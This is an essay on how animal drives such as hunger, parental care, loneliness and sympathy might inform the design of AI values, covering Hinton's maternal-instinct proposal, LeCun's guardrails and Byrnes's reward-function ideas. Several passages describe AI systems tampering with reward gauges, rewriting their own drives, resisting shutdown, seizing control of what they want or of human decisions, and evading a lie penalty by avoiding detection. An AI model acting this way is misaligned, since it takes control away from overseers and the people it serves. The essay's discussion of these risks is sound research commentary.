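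Zador's remedy is to imitate the way a few drives keep lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. The 800 neurons that drive hunger in a mouse are only about one in 90,000 of the neurons in its brain, yet throughout its life they can redirect everything it has learned about its surroundings towards finding food. The Transmitter contrasts this with language models, which developers train first on huge amounts of text and only at the end to be helpful and harmless, so these values are a veneer that is easy to strip away.

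But hunger mostly makes an animal pursue something, while the agents lacked restraint. A hungry mouse will raid another's store. Pain or disgust would be a closer model for a system that stops when it recognises harm. But those drives also respond to fairly simple signals, whereas an AI would have to recognise harm in computer code or in a conversation. Hunger is good evidence that a small controller can keep steering a large learner, but it shows little about how to make the controller respond to harm.

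### Rewards that run out

An animal can satisfy its hunger, but the cleaning robot that earned a point per crumb could never have enough points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of reward around this difference. Homeostasis is the body's tendency to keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to a set point. They define the drive D as a measure of how far the body is from its set points, and the reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces D:

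D = (|shortfall 1|^n + |shortfall 2|^n + …)^(1/m)

reward = D(before) − D(after)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive grows, and the theory fits animal behaviour best when n is larger than m and both are above 1. Take n = 4 and m = 2. If energy is the only need, D is then the square of the shortfall. An animal that is 6 units short of energy and eats meals of 2 units gets these rewards:

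| Meal | Distance from set point before | Distance after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 short | 4 short | 36 − 16 = 20 |
| Second | 4 short | 2 short | 16 − 4 = 12 |
| Third | 2 short | 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 2 over | 0 − 4 = −4 |

The same food goes from very rewarding to unpleasant. Needs also compete, so a very thirsty animal cares less about food. If the animal is 6 units short of water as well, the first meal reduces D only from 50.9 to 39.4, so the meal's reward is 11.5 instead of 20.

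The rule closes the loophole that the cleaning robot exploited by tipping out its bin. An animal at its set point that burned 2 units of energy just to eat them back would first lose 4 units of reward and then gain 4. With the later reward discounted by a factor of 0.9, its total would be −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, as long as a learner discounts the future, the behaviour that earns it the most reward also keeps its discounted drive lowest over time.

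In one simulation, a learner started 30 units from its set point without knowing which actions were good. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units away, because each step in the wrong direction brought a penalty that made the next one less likely. But this result depends on every action moving the body by only one unit and being reversible. A machine that could cause a disaster with a single mistake would not get such gradual warnings.

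Researchers have since used homeostatic rewards in larger learning systems. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines them with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from reward, to explain how animals feed themselves over long periods. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to the appetite for salt. Both papers are more about modeling animals than designing safe AI. In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues did work more relevant to AI safety, giving language models simple text-based tasks such as keeping a quantity near a target. The models often did well at first, but later ignored the target and pushed the quantity up without limit. This suggests that describing a limited goal to a language model does not reliably make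 the model pursue that goal.

### How people get around hunger

Digestion is too slow for the brain to wait and see what a meal does for the body. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain estimates the effect of food from its taste and smell and calculates the reward from that estimate. This would explain why thirsty birds in an older experiment learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for water delivered directly to the stomach.

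It also explains how a sweetener can fool the system. Suppose the animal in the table drinks something that tastes like 2 units of energy and contains none. The estimated reward is 20, but the shortfall stays at 6, so each later drink also seems to be worth 20, and the reward doesn't run out as it should. Animals can limit the damage by learning that a taste brings no calories. A machine whose reward depended on bringing a gauge to a set point might have the same weakness, because it could tamper with the gauge.

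Dieters usually give in to hunger in the end, although dieting looks like a clearer case of the learner overruling the drive. In 2001 James Anderson and colleagues pooled 29 American studies of weight-loss programmes and found that participants weighed only about 3 kilograms less after five years than when they started. Some people do hold out completely, as ten Irish republican prisoners did when they starved themselves to death in 1981. Byrnes would probably say that their loyalty and convictions drew on other drives, mainly social ones, so that one part of the reward function outweighed another. That may be right, but it would offer little reassurance to a designer relying on one particular drive to keep a machine safe, since other drives could outweigh that one too.

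Drugs weaken hunger more directly. The newer weight-loss drugs imitate gut hormones such as GLP-1, and *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* reports that drugs of this type inhibit AgRP neurons in mice. Stimulating the neurons with light partly restored the animals' appetite. People used what they had learned about chemistry to change one of the drives that govern them. A capable AI might likewise find and alter the part of itself that holds its wants. If that part were small and separate, it could be easier to find than values spread through a whole network, and a thief who had copied the system might also be able to remove it more easily.

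The drives can also shift without anyone intending it. Hunger keeps its control over many years, but diet and upbringing change the circuit behind it. In *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*, six weeks on a high-fat diet weakened the drop in mice's AgRP neuron activity when food appeared. After the mice returned to ordinary feed, the response to the sight of food recovered, but the response to fat in the gut did not. *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* reports that exposing mice to sensory cues of fat during development altered the activity of these neurons for life.

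Byrnes agrees with Zador that a small inborn system steers a large learned one, but doubts that an AI should have bodily drives. A program has no blood sugar to regulate, and a drive to maintain its own power supply would give it a reason to resist being switched off. Zador's argument does not depend on copying hunger, since a designer could still use a small inborn system to steer a learned one but give it different drives. The main problem is then choosing those drives, which studying AgRP neurons does not help with.

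Even well-chosen wants might stop restraining a system that became powerful enough. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers giving AI systems the harmless things they turn out to want, so that they have less reason to misbehave. It recommends this mainly for systems that largely want to help. It warns that satisfied systems might not try as hard, and that meeting their small wants could leave more ambitious and dangerous goals driving their behaviour. Similarly, in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, quenching the animal's thirst raises the reward for its first meal from 11.5 back to 20.

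Redwood Research also warns that AI systems with unintended but easily satisfied wants would remain at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. Having enough food today does not guarantee food next year, and if people can withdraw what a system wants, it has some reason to take control of the supply. The more powerful the system is, the easier that would be.

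## Care of the young, and the proposal to give AI maternal instincts

Parental care makes an animal look after somebody weaker, giving up some of its own food, sleep and safety. That is closer to what people want from a powerful AI than a drive like hunger, which makes an animal look after itself. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed giving AI systems maternal instincts. Whether mothers are a good model depends on what those instincts consist of, which biologists understand best in mice.

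### The neurons behind parenting in mice

Male laboratory mice that have never mated usually attack newborn pups. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, found that males still attacked pups up to 12 days after mating. At 17 to 20 days, just before their own pups were due, they had stopped, and half of them were looking after the pups. By 25 to 27 days, all of them were. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015), the care lasts until pups reach weaning age, about three weeks after birth, and then the males become infanticidal again. Because of this timing, a male mostly spares his own offspring without having to recognise them.

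The attacks depend on the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose that detects chemical signals from other animals. Virgin males with a genetic defect in this organ attacked far less, and many of them built nests and groomed the pups. So virgin males have the circuits for care, but signals from the organ normally suppress those circuits.

Wu and colleagues then looked for those circuits by staining brain cells that had recently been active. Both fathers and females caring for young had active cells in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. Between 33 and 44 percent of the active cells there contained galanin, a small signalling protein. Males and females have about the same number of these galanin neurons.

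Killing the neurons with a toxin largely abolished care. Three weeks after mating, two of the 14 males that had lost more than half of these neurons behaved like fathers. Nine of 12 littermates did so after the same injection, but they lacked the gene that makes the toxin work. Virgin females with similar losses stopped caring for pups, and many attacked them. Most nursing mothers failed to carry their pups back to the nest. None of the mothers or fathers became aggressive, however, so mating must also suppress the attacks in some other way.

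In the reverse experiment, light from an optical fibre switched the neurons on whenever a virgin male touched a pup with his snout. Six males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light but in only two of 18 with it. The light also made them groom the pups at length. These males had never looked after pups, so they cannot have learned to groom them by practice.

The light produced grooming but no other parental behaviour. In fathers, the extra grooming reduced the time spent crouching over the pups. *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation. Different groups of galanin neurons send fibres to different parts of the brain, and separately affect grooming, the effort a mouse makes to reach pups, and its interest in other adults. The parental instinct therefore consists of several mechanisms that normally work together.

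One of those mechanisms makes pups rewarding. *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood* traces a mother's motivation to connections between the medial preoptic area and the dopamine system. In a 1969 experiment by Warren Wilsoncroft, mother rats pressed a bar hundreds of times when each press delivered a pup.

### What caregivers learn

Female mice learn some maternal behaviour from each other. Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, filmed virgin females living with a mother and her litter. At first the virgins ignored the pups. The mother chased them back to the nest whenever they left it, hundreds of times over four days. The virgins she chased most on the first day were the most likely to be retrieving pups by the end of that day (a correlation of 0.75). Virgins living with a mother began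 to retrieve pups reliably on the second day, earlier than virgins living with only pups.

Many virgins that did not live with a family learned to retrieve pups by watching a mother do it 40 times over four days. Some of them watched from behind a barrier.

| What the virgin could see | Virgins that began retrieving |
| --- | --- |
| Mother and pups, no barrier | 11 of 15 |
| Mother and pups, through a clear barrier | 12 of 19 |
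| Nothing, because the barrier was opaque | 2 of 18 |
| Mother and pups, through a clear barrier, but the virgin lacked receptors for oxytocin | 3 of 10 |

Oxytocin, a hormone that the hypothalamus releases during birth and nursing, also acts in the brain. When the virgin mice saw a mother retrieving pups, cells in their hypothalamus became active, including oxytocin-making cells that connect to the auditory cortex. As the virgins learned to retrieve pups themselves, their auditory cortex responded more strongly to pups' distress calls. When a drug blocked oxytocin there, only two of 10 began retrieving, compared with seven of nine that received salt water. Silencing the oxytocin cells delayed learning but made little difference once a mouse had learned. This fits Byrnes's division of the brain well, since a signal from the hypothalamus seems to teach the cortex which sounds matter.

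Wu and colleagues describe virgin female mice as caring for pups spontaneously, whereas Carcea and colleagues' virgins had to learn. The two laboratories may have used different strains or tests, and retrieving a pup is only one part of care. Virgin rats are somewhere in between, avoiding unfamiliar pups at first but starting to care for them after days together, or sooner if an experimenter gives them the hormones of late pregnancy.

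Monkeys seem to need more experience. In 1966 Harry Harlow and colleagues described 20 rhesus mothers that had grown up without mothers or companions. Most ignored or attacked their first infant, although some did better with a second. Giving birth, with all its hormones, therefore isn't enough to make a monkey care for her infant. The study doesn't show which missing experience mattered, because the monkeys had been deprived of nearly all social life.

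The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy takes a similar view of people. She told National Geographic (2018) that hormones prime a mother to respond to her baby, and that the mother then learns step by step from the baby's signals. Caregivers who have not given birth change too. Hrdy and her husband both had a rise in oxytocin when they became grandparents. In 2014 Eyal Abraham, Ruth Feldman and colleagues scanned 89 new parents as they watched films of themselves with their babies. The amygdala responded more strongly in mothers who did most of the childcare than in fathers who helped. In gay fathers raising a baby without a mother, it responded about as strongly as in those mothers. Across both groups of fathers, those who spent more hours on childcare had a closer link between the amygdala and a region that helps people read each other's behaviour. The men who took on more care may have differed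 beforehand, but pregnancy cannot explain the result.

Human care is also conditional. In parts of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, parents left large numbers of newborns at foundling homes, where most of them died. In *Mother Nature* (1999), Hrdy argues that mothers have always been more likely to abandon a baby when they were poor or had no help. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found in the 1980s that Canadian step-parents killed small children at many times the rate of genetic parents, although such killings were very rare in both groups.

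### Hinton's proposal

Hinton made his proposal at a conference in Las Vegas. He expects any capable AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, because both help with almost any task. He thinks people will not be able to dominate a system much more intelligent than they are, so he wants it to care about them. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reports that Hinton chose mothers because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

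He has not said how to build such an instinct. Three weeks before the conference, he said of making an AI benevolent, "We don't know how to do that," in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an episode of the podcast One Decision. He compared a developer's control over a neural network to a parent's control over a child. He said that rewards and punishments help but good examples matter more, and that chatbots learn from everything on the web, including the diaries of serial killers.

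By September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton was describing a gap between the proposal and existing systems, whose main concern, he said, "is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He also said that a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, simply to get things done. He repeated the proposal in October at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report by the news agency EFE, contrasts an obedient assistant with a mother programmed to look after a helpless baby.

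Hinton seems to have become less sure that the instinct would last. In Las Vegas he said that most AI mothers would not want to remove it, because they would not want people to die. In Tenerife, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he questioned whether developers could give an AI a protective drive that would last once the AI could rewrite its own code.

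The earlier argument has some force against deliberate removal of the maternal drive, but it doesn't cover gradual weakening. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her child would refuse it, because she would judge the pill by what it would do to the child. But she might well take one that made the crying less upsetting, and after enough changes of that kind she might respond less when the child needed her. An AI could also weaken the drive by accident while rewriting itself for another purpose.

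In June 2025 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, but in October 2026 he gave Alpañés (2026) a figure of 1 percent, in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*.

### LeCun's built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of "objective-driven AI", which he had proposed for years. In this design, a system can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that he named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important guardrails and called them "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans". He would also add many simple guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect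 humanity* gives one example, a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, starts from the idea that objectives also drive the behaviour of people and animals. His system would have a world model, a learned program that predicts the results of actions. Before acting, it would compare possible plans and choose the one with the lowest predicted cost:

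cost of a plan = task cost + w₁·(breach of guardrail 1) + w₂·(breach of guardrail 2) + …

The weights w₁, w₂, … determine how much each guardrail counts. Suppose a robot has to carry a knife across a kitchen, and the task cost is the time it takes in seconds. Going straight past a person takes 2 seconds and breaks the knife rule, which adds 100, for a total of 102. Going around the person takes 6 seconds and breaks no rule, for a total of 6, so the robot goes around. But if its world model doesn't include the person, the robot calculates a total of only 2 for the direct route and takes it.

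LeCun expects guardrails to make AI "safe by construction", in the words of Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, and compares the task to making aircraft safe. The approach has an advantage over training a model to behave well, because the system has to check every plan against the guardrails. A programmer could probably write a usable measure of a breach of the knife rule. Empathy is much harder, because somebody would have to turn it into a number that a program can calculate from a predicted future, and that has the problems of hand-written objectives. Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun's plan left this part unsolved.

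LeCun's published work has concentrated on the world model. In June 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given a picture of the desired result, the model chose the movements whose predicted outcome best matched it. The robot therefore had a task objective but no guardrail for empathy or submission. In November 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun published LeJEPA, a simpler way to train models of this type. LeCun then left Meta and founded the company Advanced Machine Intelligence to develop world models. Better predictions would make guardrails more reliable, but a designer would still have to decide what the guardrails should measure.

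### Could a machine have the instinct?

The philosopher Paul Thagard considers maternal AI implausible because a mother's care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. As *TechCentral.ie* summarises his objection, a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how it behaved once its incentives changed. *TechCentral.ie* adds that people use the mother metaphor because they have no engineering answer to the problem of control.

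Hinton had already given a partial reply to Thagard on *One Decision*. An embarrassed person blushes and also avoids the situation in future, and Hinton thinks a robot could avoid the situation without blushing. Fabbretti (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*, reports that Hinton also believes AI is already conscious, which many scientists reject. His reply doesn't depend on that claim, because to protect people an AI would have to act as a caring being does, whatever it feels.

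The experiments on mice give Hinton some support. Stimulating galanin neurons with light made males groom pups without the hormonal changes that prepare a father, so one trigger can partly replace another within a mouse's brain. But everything downstream of those neurons was still living tissue, and nobody has reproduced the whole system in software. Thagard's point about incentives is harder to answer. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with him but denies that biochemistry is the only problem, partly because a machine that simulates emotions does so strategically. Biology doesn't guarantee care either, since a male mouse with all the right chemistry protects pups in one month and kills them in another.

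Other critics doubt that there is a maternal instinct for engineers to copy. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity From Evil AI*, asks whether one exists at all, and Genetic Literacy Project's *Mom brain how can science explain maternal instincts* (2022) quotes Hrdy as saying that the science doesn't support the idea. "It's a process," she says. "It's not a switch." But Hrdy also told *National Geographic* that all female mammals have maternal responses. She rejects the idea that every woman who gives birth is automatically ready to care for her baby. That leaves room for an inborn readiness that needs the right hormones, signals and experience. It also suggests that an engineer would have to give an AI the equivalent of an upbringing as well as a drive.

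### Who would be the baby?

Mice respond to a pup's smell and ultrasonic calls, according to *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*. Both signals reach the brain by fixed routes, as taste does. An AI that works through text has no equally dependable sign that a person needs help, because another program can write the same words. A designer could train a detector for people in distress, but the AI would care about whatever set off the detector. Reed warblers make this mistake when they feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their eggs out of the nest. They feed it partly because its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood.

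A caregiver can also stop a baby's crying without meeting the baby's need. In Victorian Britain, many parents and nurses quietened babies with syrups containing opium, and some of the babies died. An AI that found human distress unpleasant could likewise suppress the distress without addressing its cause, perhaps with more effective drugs.

Hormones would be easier to replace. They prepare an animal to care for young at the right time, and a designer could leave the equivalent setting on permanently. That would avoid a change like the male mouse's return to infanticide, though the setting would be as vulnerable to tampering as an artificial hunger circuit.

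Parents are not impartial, either. Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love, with Implications for Other Social Bonds* explains that mother rats are attracted to pups in general, while a ewe bonds with her own lamb. She learns its smell within hours of the birth and then butts away other lambs that try to suckle. An AI that bonded this way with its owner, or with the company that built it, might be dangerous to everyone else. The rat is a better model, but even a mother rat attacks intruders near her nest. Byrnes focuses instead on sympathy towards people in general.

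A baby's control over its mother is also narrower than Hinton's argument requires. Crying can get her out of bed at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or stop her from taking away a pair of scissors. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers explained why mother and baby should often disagree even about care. A mother is equally related to all her offspring, so natural selection favours her saving some effort for the others, while each of them gains by demanding more than its share. This conflict usually arises over weaning, and the mother normally wins.

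Human parents eventually give up control because children grow up and can look after themselves. People would not catch up with a superintelligent AI, so an AI mother might see no reason to stop making decisions for them. LeCun's guardrail of submission to humans is meant to prevent this, but it can conflict with empathy. If a man with lung disease asks a household robot for cigarettes, submission favours fetching them and empathy may favour refusing. Under LeCun's formula, the robot's choice depends on how much weight each is given. A designer who weights submission heavily enough to protect people's freedom also makes the robot more willing to help them harm themselves.

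## Sympathy and approval, and the proposal to build social drives into AI

Adults seek each other's company, and they care how their friends feel and what their friends think of them. Byrnes attributes these motives to a handful of inborn drives, and he hopes engineers can write similar ones into an AI's reward function. Nobody has found the circuits he proposes for sympathy and approval, but biologists have traced two simpler social drives in rodents, one for company and one for play.

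### Loneliness in mice

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which found the neurons behind parenting in mice, has also looked for the neurons behind loneliness. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated adult female mice from the sisters they lived with and kept them alone for up to five days. The researchers then reunited the sisters for ten minutes and measured how long they interacted.

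Mice sought more contact the longer they had been alone. After five days alone, an hour together was enough to satisfy them. The need for company behaves rather like hunger, building up with deprivation and fading once it is met. All six strains of mice sought more contact after isolation, but the size of the increase varied greatly between strains, which suggests that genes affect how much a mouse minds being alone.

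The researchers then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, which is in the same part of the hypothalamus as the parenting neurons. They found two groups of cells and used light to switch each group on or off.

| | Isolation neurons | Reunion neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When they are active | While the mouse is alone | When it is back with its sister |
| Switching them on | Mice that already had company sought more contact | Isolated mice sought less contact |
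| Whether mice liked the stimulation | They avoided the place where it happened | They preferred the place where it happened |
| Switching them off | Isolated mice sought less contact | No clear change |

About 80 percent of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so company seems to turn the unpleasant signal off. Company is also rewarding, since dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, when the sisters met again.

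Mice detect company mainly by touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated wall but not touch them were as eager for company after three days as mice that had been completely alone. A soft cloth could partly replace a sister's touch. Isolated mice of the most sociable strain preferred a cloth-lined tunnel to a bare one, and after 30 trips through the cloth they sought less contact with other mice. Running through it reduced activity in more than 90 percent of the isolation neurons and excited about a third of the reunion neurons.

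The experiment shows that a few cells in the hypothalamus can make company rewarding by responding to touch, without any concept of a sister. Cloth can fool these cells, much as a sweetener fools hunger, and they make a mouse want another mouse nearby whether or not the other mouse is well. Because these mice had all grown up in company, the experiment doesn't show that the drive develops without social experience.

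### Tickling and play in rats

Young rats play by chasing, wrestling and pinning each other, chirping at around 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. According to *Crying With Laughter*, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp got the idea of tickling rats by hand from a study of this play he had done two decades earlier. He and Jeffrey Burgdorf got the most chirps by tickling the whole body and repeatedly pinning the rat on its back.

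Rats still play after their cortex has been removed, so the basic mechanism must be deeper in the brain. Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray*, studied the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region whose upper part starts a mouse's escape from a looming disc. When they blocked the whole region with a drug in four rats, the animals chirped less when tickled and were less willing to chase the experimenter's hand.

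They also recorded from 85 cells there. Tickling the belly excited 48 of them, and chasing the hand excited 41 of the 82 tested. Many cells on the sides of the region responded strongly to both. A tickled rat lies on its back and is touched a lot, while a chasing rat runs and is hardly touched, so cells that respond to both probably reflect playfulness rather than a particular movement or sensation. The same cells were less active in surroundings that made the rats anxious. Silencing the sides of the region with light disrupted both play and ticklishness.

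Rats also don't seem to need much practice at wrestling to enjoy being tickled. In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, Liu, Ilčíková and colleagues (2023) let some young males play only under a ceiling a few centimetres high, where no rat could pin another, and gave others a partner from a less playful strain. When later tickled, both groups chirped as much as rats that had played normally. The deprivation was mild, since all the rats had some company and had lived with their litters for three weeks, but the result counts against the idea that rats learn to enjoy rough contact by wrestling.

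They do learn whom to seek it from. Rats normally avoid human hands. Hayashi, Tateishi and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats*, tickled adolescent rats for ten days, but only when a rat stood up against the wall. By the end the rats stood up more often, chirped, licked the hand and climbed onto it. They also came to prefer the room where they were tickled, unless a drug blocked oxytocin receptors in one part of the hypothalamus. The hand had gained value because it delivered an inborn reward, just as the smell of a bakery gains value for someone who has eaten its cake.

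### Laughter as a worked example

Byrnes used laughter to practise for harder problems. In *A Theory of Laughter*, he takes up an old idea that laughter is a play signal, like a dog's bow. Play gives an animal practice for dangerous situations, and the signal keeps a mock fight from turning into a real one. He proposes that a group of cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem sets off laughter when two conditions hold together:

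- other inborn circuits signal some danger, of the kind that makes the heart beat faster
- they also signal, more strongly, that the animal is safe

Tickling meets both conditions when a friend does it. Sudden touch on the ribs or neck sets off a defensive startle, while the friend's presence signals safety. Tickling by an attacker produces screams because nothing signals safety. People can't tickle themselves because they don't startle at touches they expect. Very hard tickling stops being funny once the alarm outweighs the sense of safety.

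So far the theory covers only touch and other simple triggers. But people laugh at remarks, and no gene can specify a circuit for recognising a remark. Byrnes's answer is the Thought Assessor, his hypothetical circuit for predicting inborn reactions. Suppose an uncle walks his fingers across the table towards a small girl and then tickles her:

1. The fingers reach her ribs, and the inborn circuit makes her laugh.
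2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from her cortex, including those for "uncle" and "creeping fingers". It had predicted no laughter, so it registers an error and strengthens its connections from whichever concepts were active.
3. After a few games, the creeping fingers alone make it predict laughter.
4. That prediction travels to the inborn circuit, which reacts as if the tickling had begun. The girl laughs before her uncle touches her.

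The prediction grows with each game, much as a learned value does, but the Thought Assessor predicts a bodily reaction instead of future reward. The genome has to connect the Thought Assessor to the laughter circuit but does not have to specify which cells will come to mean "uncle", so the symbol grounding problem does not arise.

A thought can supply the danger or the safety in the same way. Byrnes suggests that many jokes switch the listener quickly between an alarming and a harmless view of a situation, so that both signals are briefly present together. Ordinary conversation also supplies both, in the form of mild embarrassment among friends. The psychologist Robert Provine found that only 10 to 20 percent of the comments people laughed at in public were even remotely humorous.

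Part of this has experimental support. The play cells that Gloveli and colleagues found are in the expected part of the brain, respond to tickling, and become less active during anxiety. In people, tickling and laughter activate the hypothalamus and the same midbrain region, according to *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*. But nobody has found cells that combine signals of danger and safety in the way Byrnes describes. One candidate was a small cluster in the hypothalamus whose destruction cut rats' chirping more than tenfold. Other experiments suggest that this cluster is for defence, so destroying it may have reduced chirping by removing the danger signal or by damaging the actual laughter cells nearby.

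The theory is also hard to refute. Byrnes originally included a third condition, that the animal must be in company, but dropped it partly because an autistic reader's experience contradicted it. He admits that he could explain away many counterexamples by saying that "danger" and "safety" are only rough names for the real signals, and that a reader might fairly call this unfalsifiable. Finding the cells would settle the question, and he proposes looking for them by tracing the connections into the midbrain play region.

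### How someone else's feelings could be rewarding

Sympathy is harder to explain than laughter because its trigger is inside another person. A brainstem can detect a friend's face or voice, but not that she has just lost her job. Byrnes's solution, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), starts from the observation that thoughts can reward or punish people.

In his example, you see a spider and close your eyes. The spider is still there, but the inborn detector in your brainstem no longer responds. If the punishment came only from that detector, your brain would soon learn that closing your eyes solves the problem. A Thought Assessor prevents this because the thought of the unseen spider sets off the real reaction, so the punishment continues.

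This works only if the Thought Assessor learns at the right moments. If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about a singer, you should learn to fear spiders and not singers. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider and allows the Thought Assessor to learn only while attention is on what the eyes see. During a daydream, the Thought Assessor still makes predictions but doesn't update them.

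He applies the same mechanism to feelings. Throughout your life, a Thought Assessor learns the link between your concept of a feeling, such as stress, and the actual state of your body. If your friend Zoe walks in looking stressed, her face and voice set off inborn detectors, which turn on a signal that means roughly "thinking of a person". For a fraction of a second, that signal draws attention away from your own body. Your concept of stress is now active because of Zoe. The Thought Assessor produces its usual output for stress, but it does not learn from your own body being calm. Because the "thinking of a person" signal is on, the Steering Subsystem can treat that output as information about Zoe.

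The Steering Subsystem then has to decide whether her feeling is good or bad news. Byrnes thinks it keeps track of whether the person in mind is a friend or an enemy, and how much is at stake in dealing with them. In simplified form:

reward = side × importance × pleasure the other person seems to feel

Side is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If a friend's pain counts as −6 and the importance is 0.5, the reward is −3, which is unpleasant. For an enemy in the same pain, the reward is +3. If the friend is also your boss, the importance might be 1 and the reward −6.

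The same circuit could explain why people want to be liked. Byrnes points out that it should respond most strongly when someone looks you in the eye or calls your name. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about you, so if you sense that they are pleased, they are often pleased with you. You therefore learn to seek your friends' good opinion as well as their happiness. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he names the four resulting kinds of reward.

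| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking of you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to anger them |

A person can get some Approval Reward right away, even when alone, by imagining how an admired friend would react. Byrnes thinks pride and a sense of oneself as honest or kind develop from this habit.

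Sympathy Reward doesn't always lead to kindness. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, helping her is one way to stop feeling bad, but looking away is often easier. People can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, less than human or not really suffering. Byrnes thinks the wish to be visibly compassionate is one reason people don't always look away. The reward can also respond to something that has no feelings, such as a teddy bear.

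### How much of this has evidence behind it

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of his theory. He is sure about inborn detectors and Thought Assessors, fairly comfortable with the brief simulation of someone else's feelings, and much less sure about the circuit that turns that simulation into reward. He cannot say where in the brain the signals for "thinking of a person" and "friend or enemy" are.

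Several experiments fit the theory without testing its mechanism. In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats release a trapped rat, but only if it belongs to a strain they know. Byrnes notes that rats might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, which would not require them to simulate its feelings. In 2006 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned people while they watched others receive painful shocks. When the person in pain had played fairly in an earlier game, the watchers' brains showed activity that usually goes with feeling pain. In men, this response was much weaker if the person had cheated, and areas linked to reward became more active. This difference is close to the change of sign Byrnes proposes.

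Approval also seems to act as a reward. Keise Izuma and colleagues reported in 2008 that hearing strangers' praise activated some of the same parts of the striatum as winning money. But adults have had decades to learn that popular people get more of what they want. Neither scanning study can show that the reward is inborn, or that one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval.

Some people are compassionate but care little about being admired, and others are the reverse, which is also hard to explain if a single circuit produces both drives. Byrnes replies that the difference depends on what triggers the circuit. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly get rewards that concern herself, and would grow up wanting approval more than other people's happiness. This is still only a conjecture, but researchers could test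 it by measuring such reactions in small children and following them for years.

### Designing a reward function

Byrnes studies the neuroscience to prepare for an engineering problem. He expects that someone will eventually build a brain-like AGI, and thinks programmers will be able to influence what it wants mainly through its reward function. The reward function may take up very little of the code, but if programmers change one sign in it to reward a game-playing program for losing instead of winning, the program becomes very good at losing.

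Yet a textbook on reinforcement learning may have a few paragraphs on choosing a reward function and hundreds of pages on how to maximise it. Byrnes sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI mostly study how the brain learns from reward and neglect what it finds rewarding. In 2025 he called for a field of "reward function design". In one of his examples, a rule meant to punish an AI for lying in practice punishes it for getting caught, because the rule can only punish lies that somebody detects.

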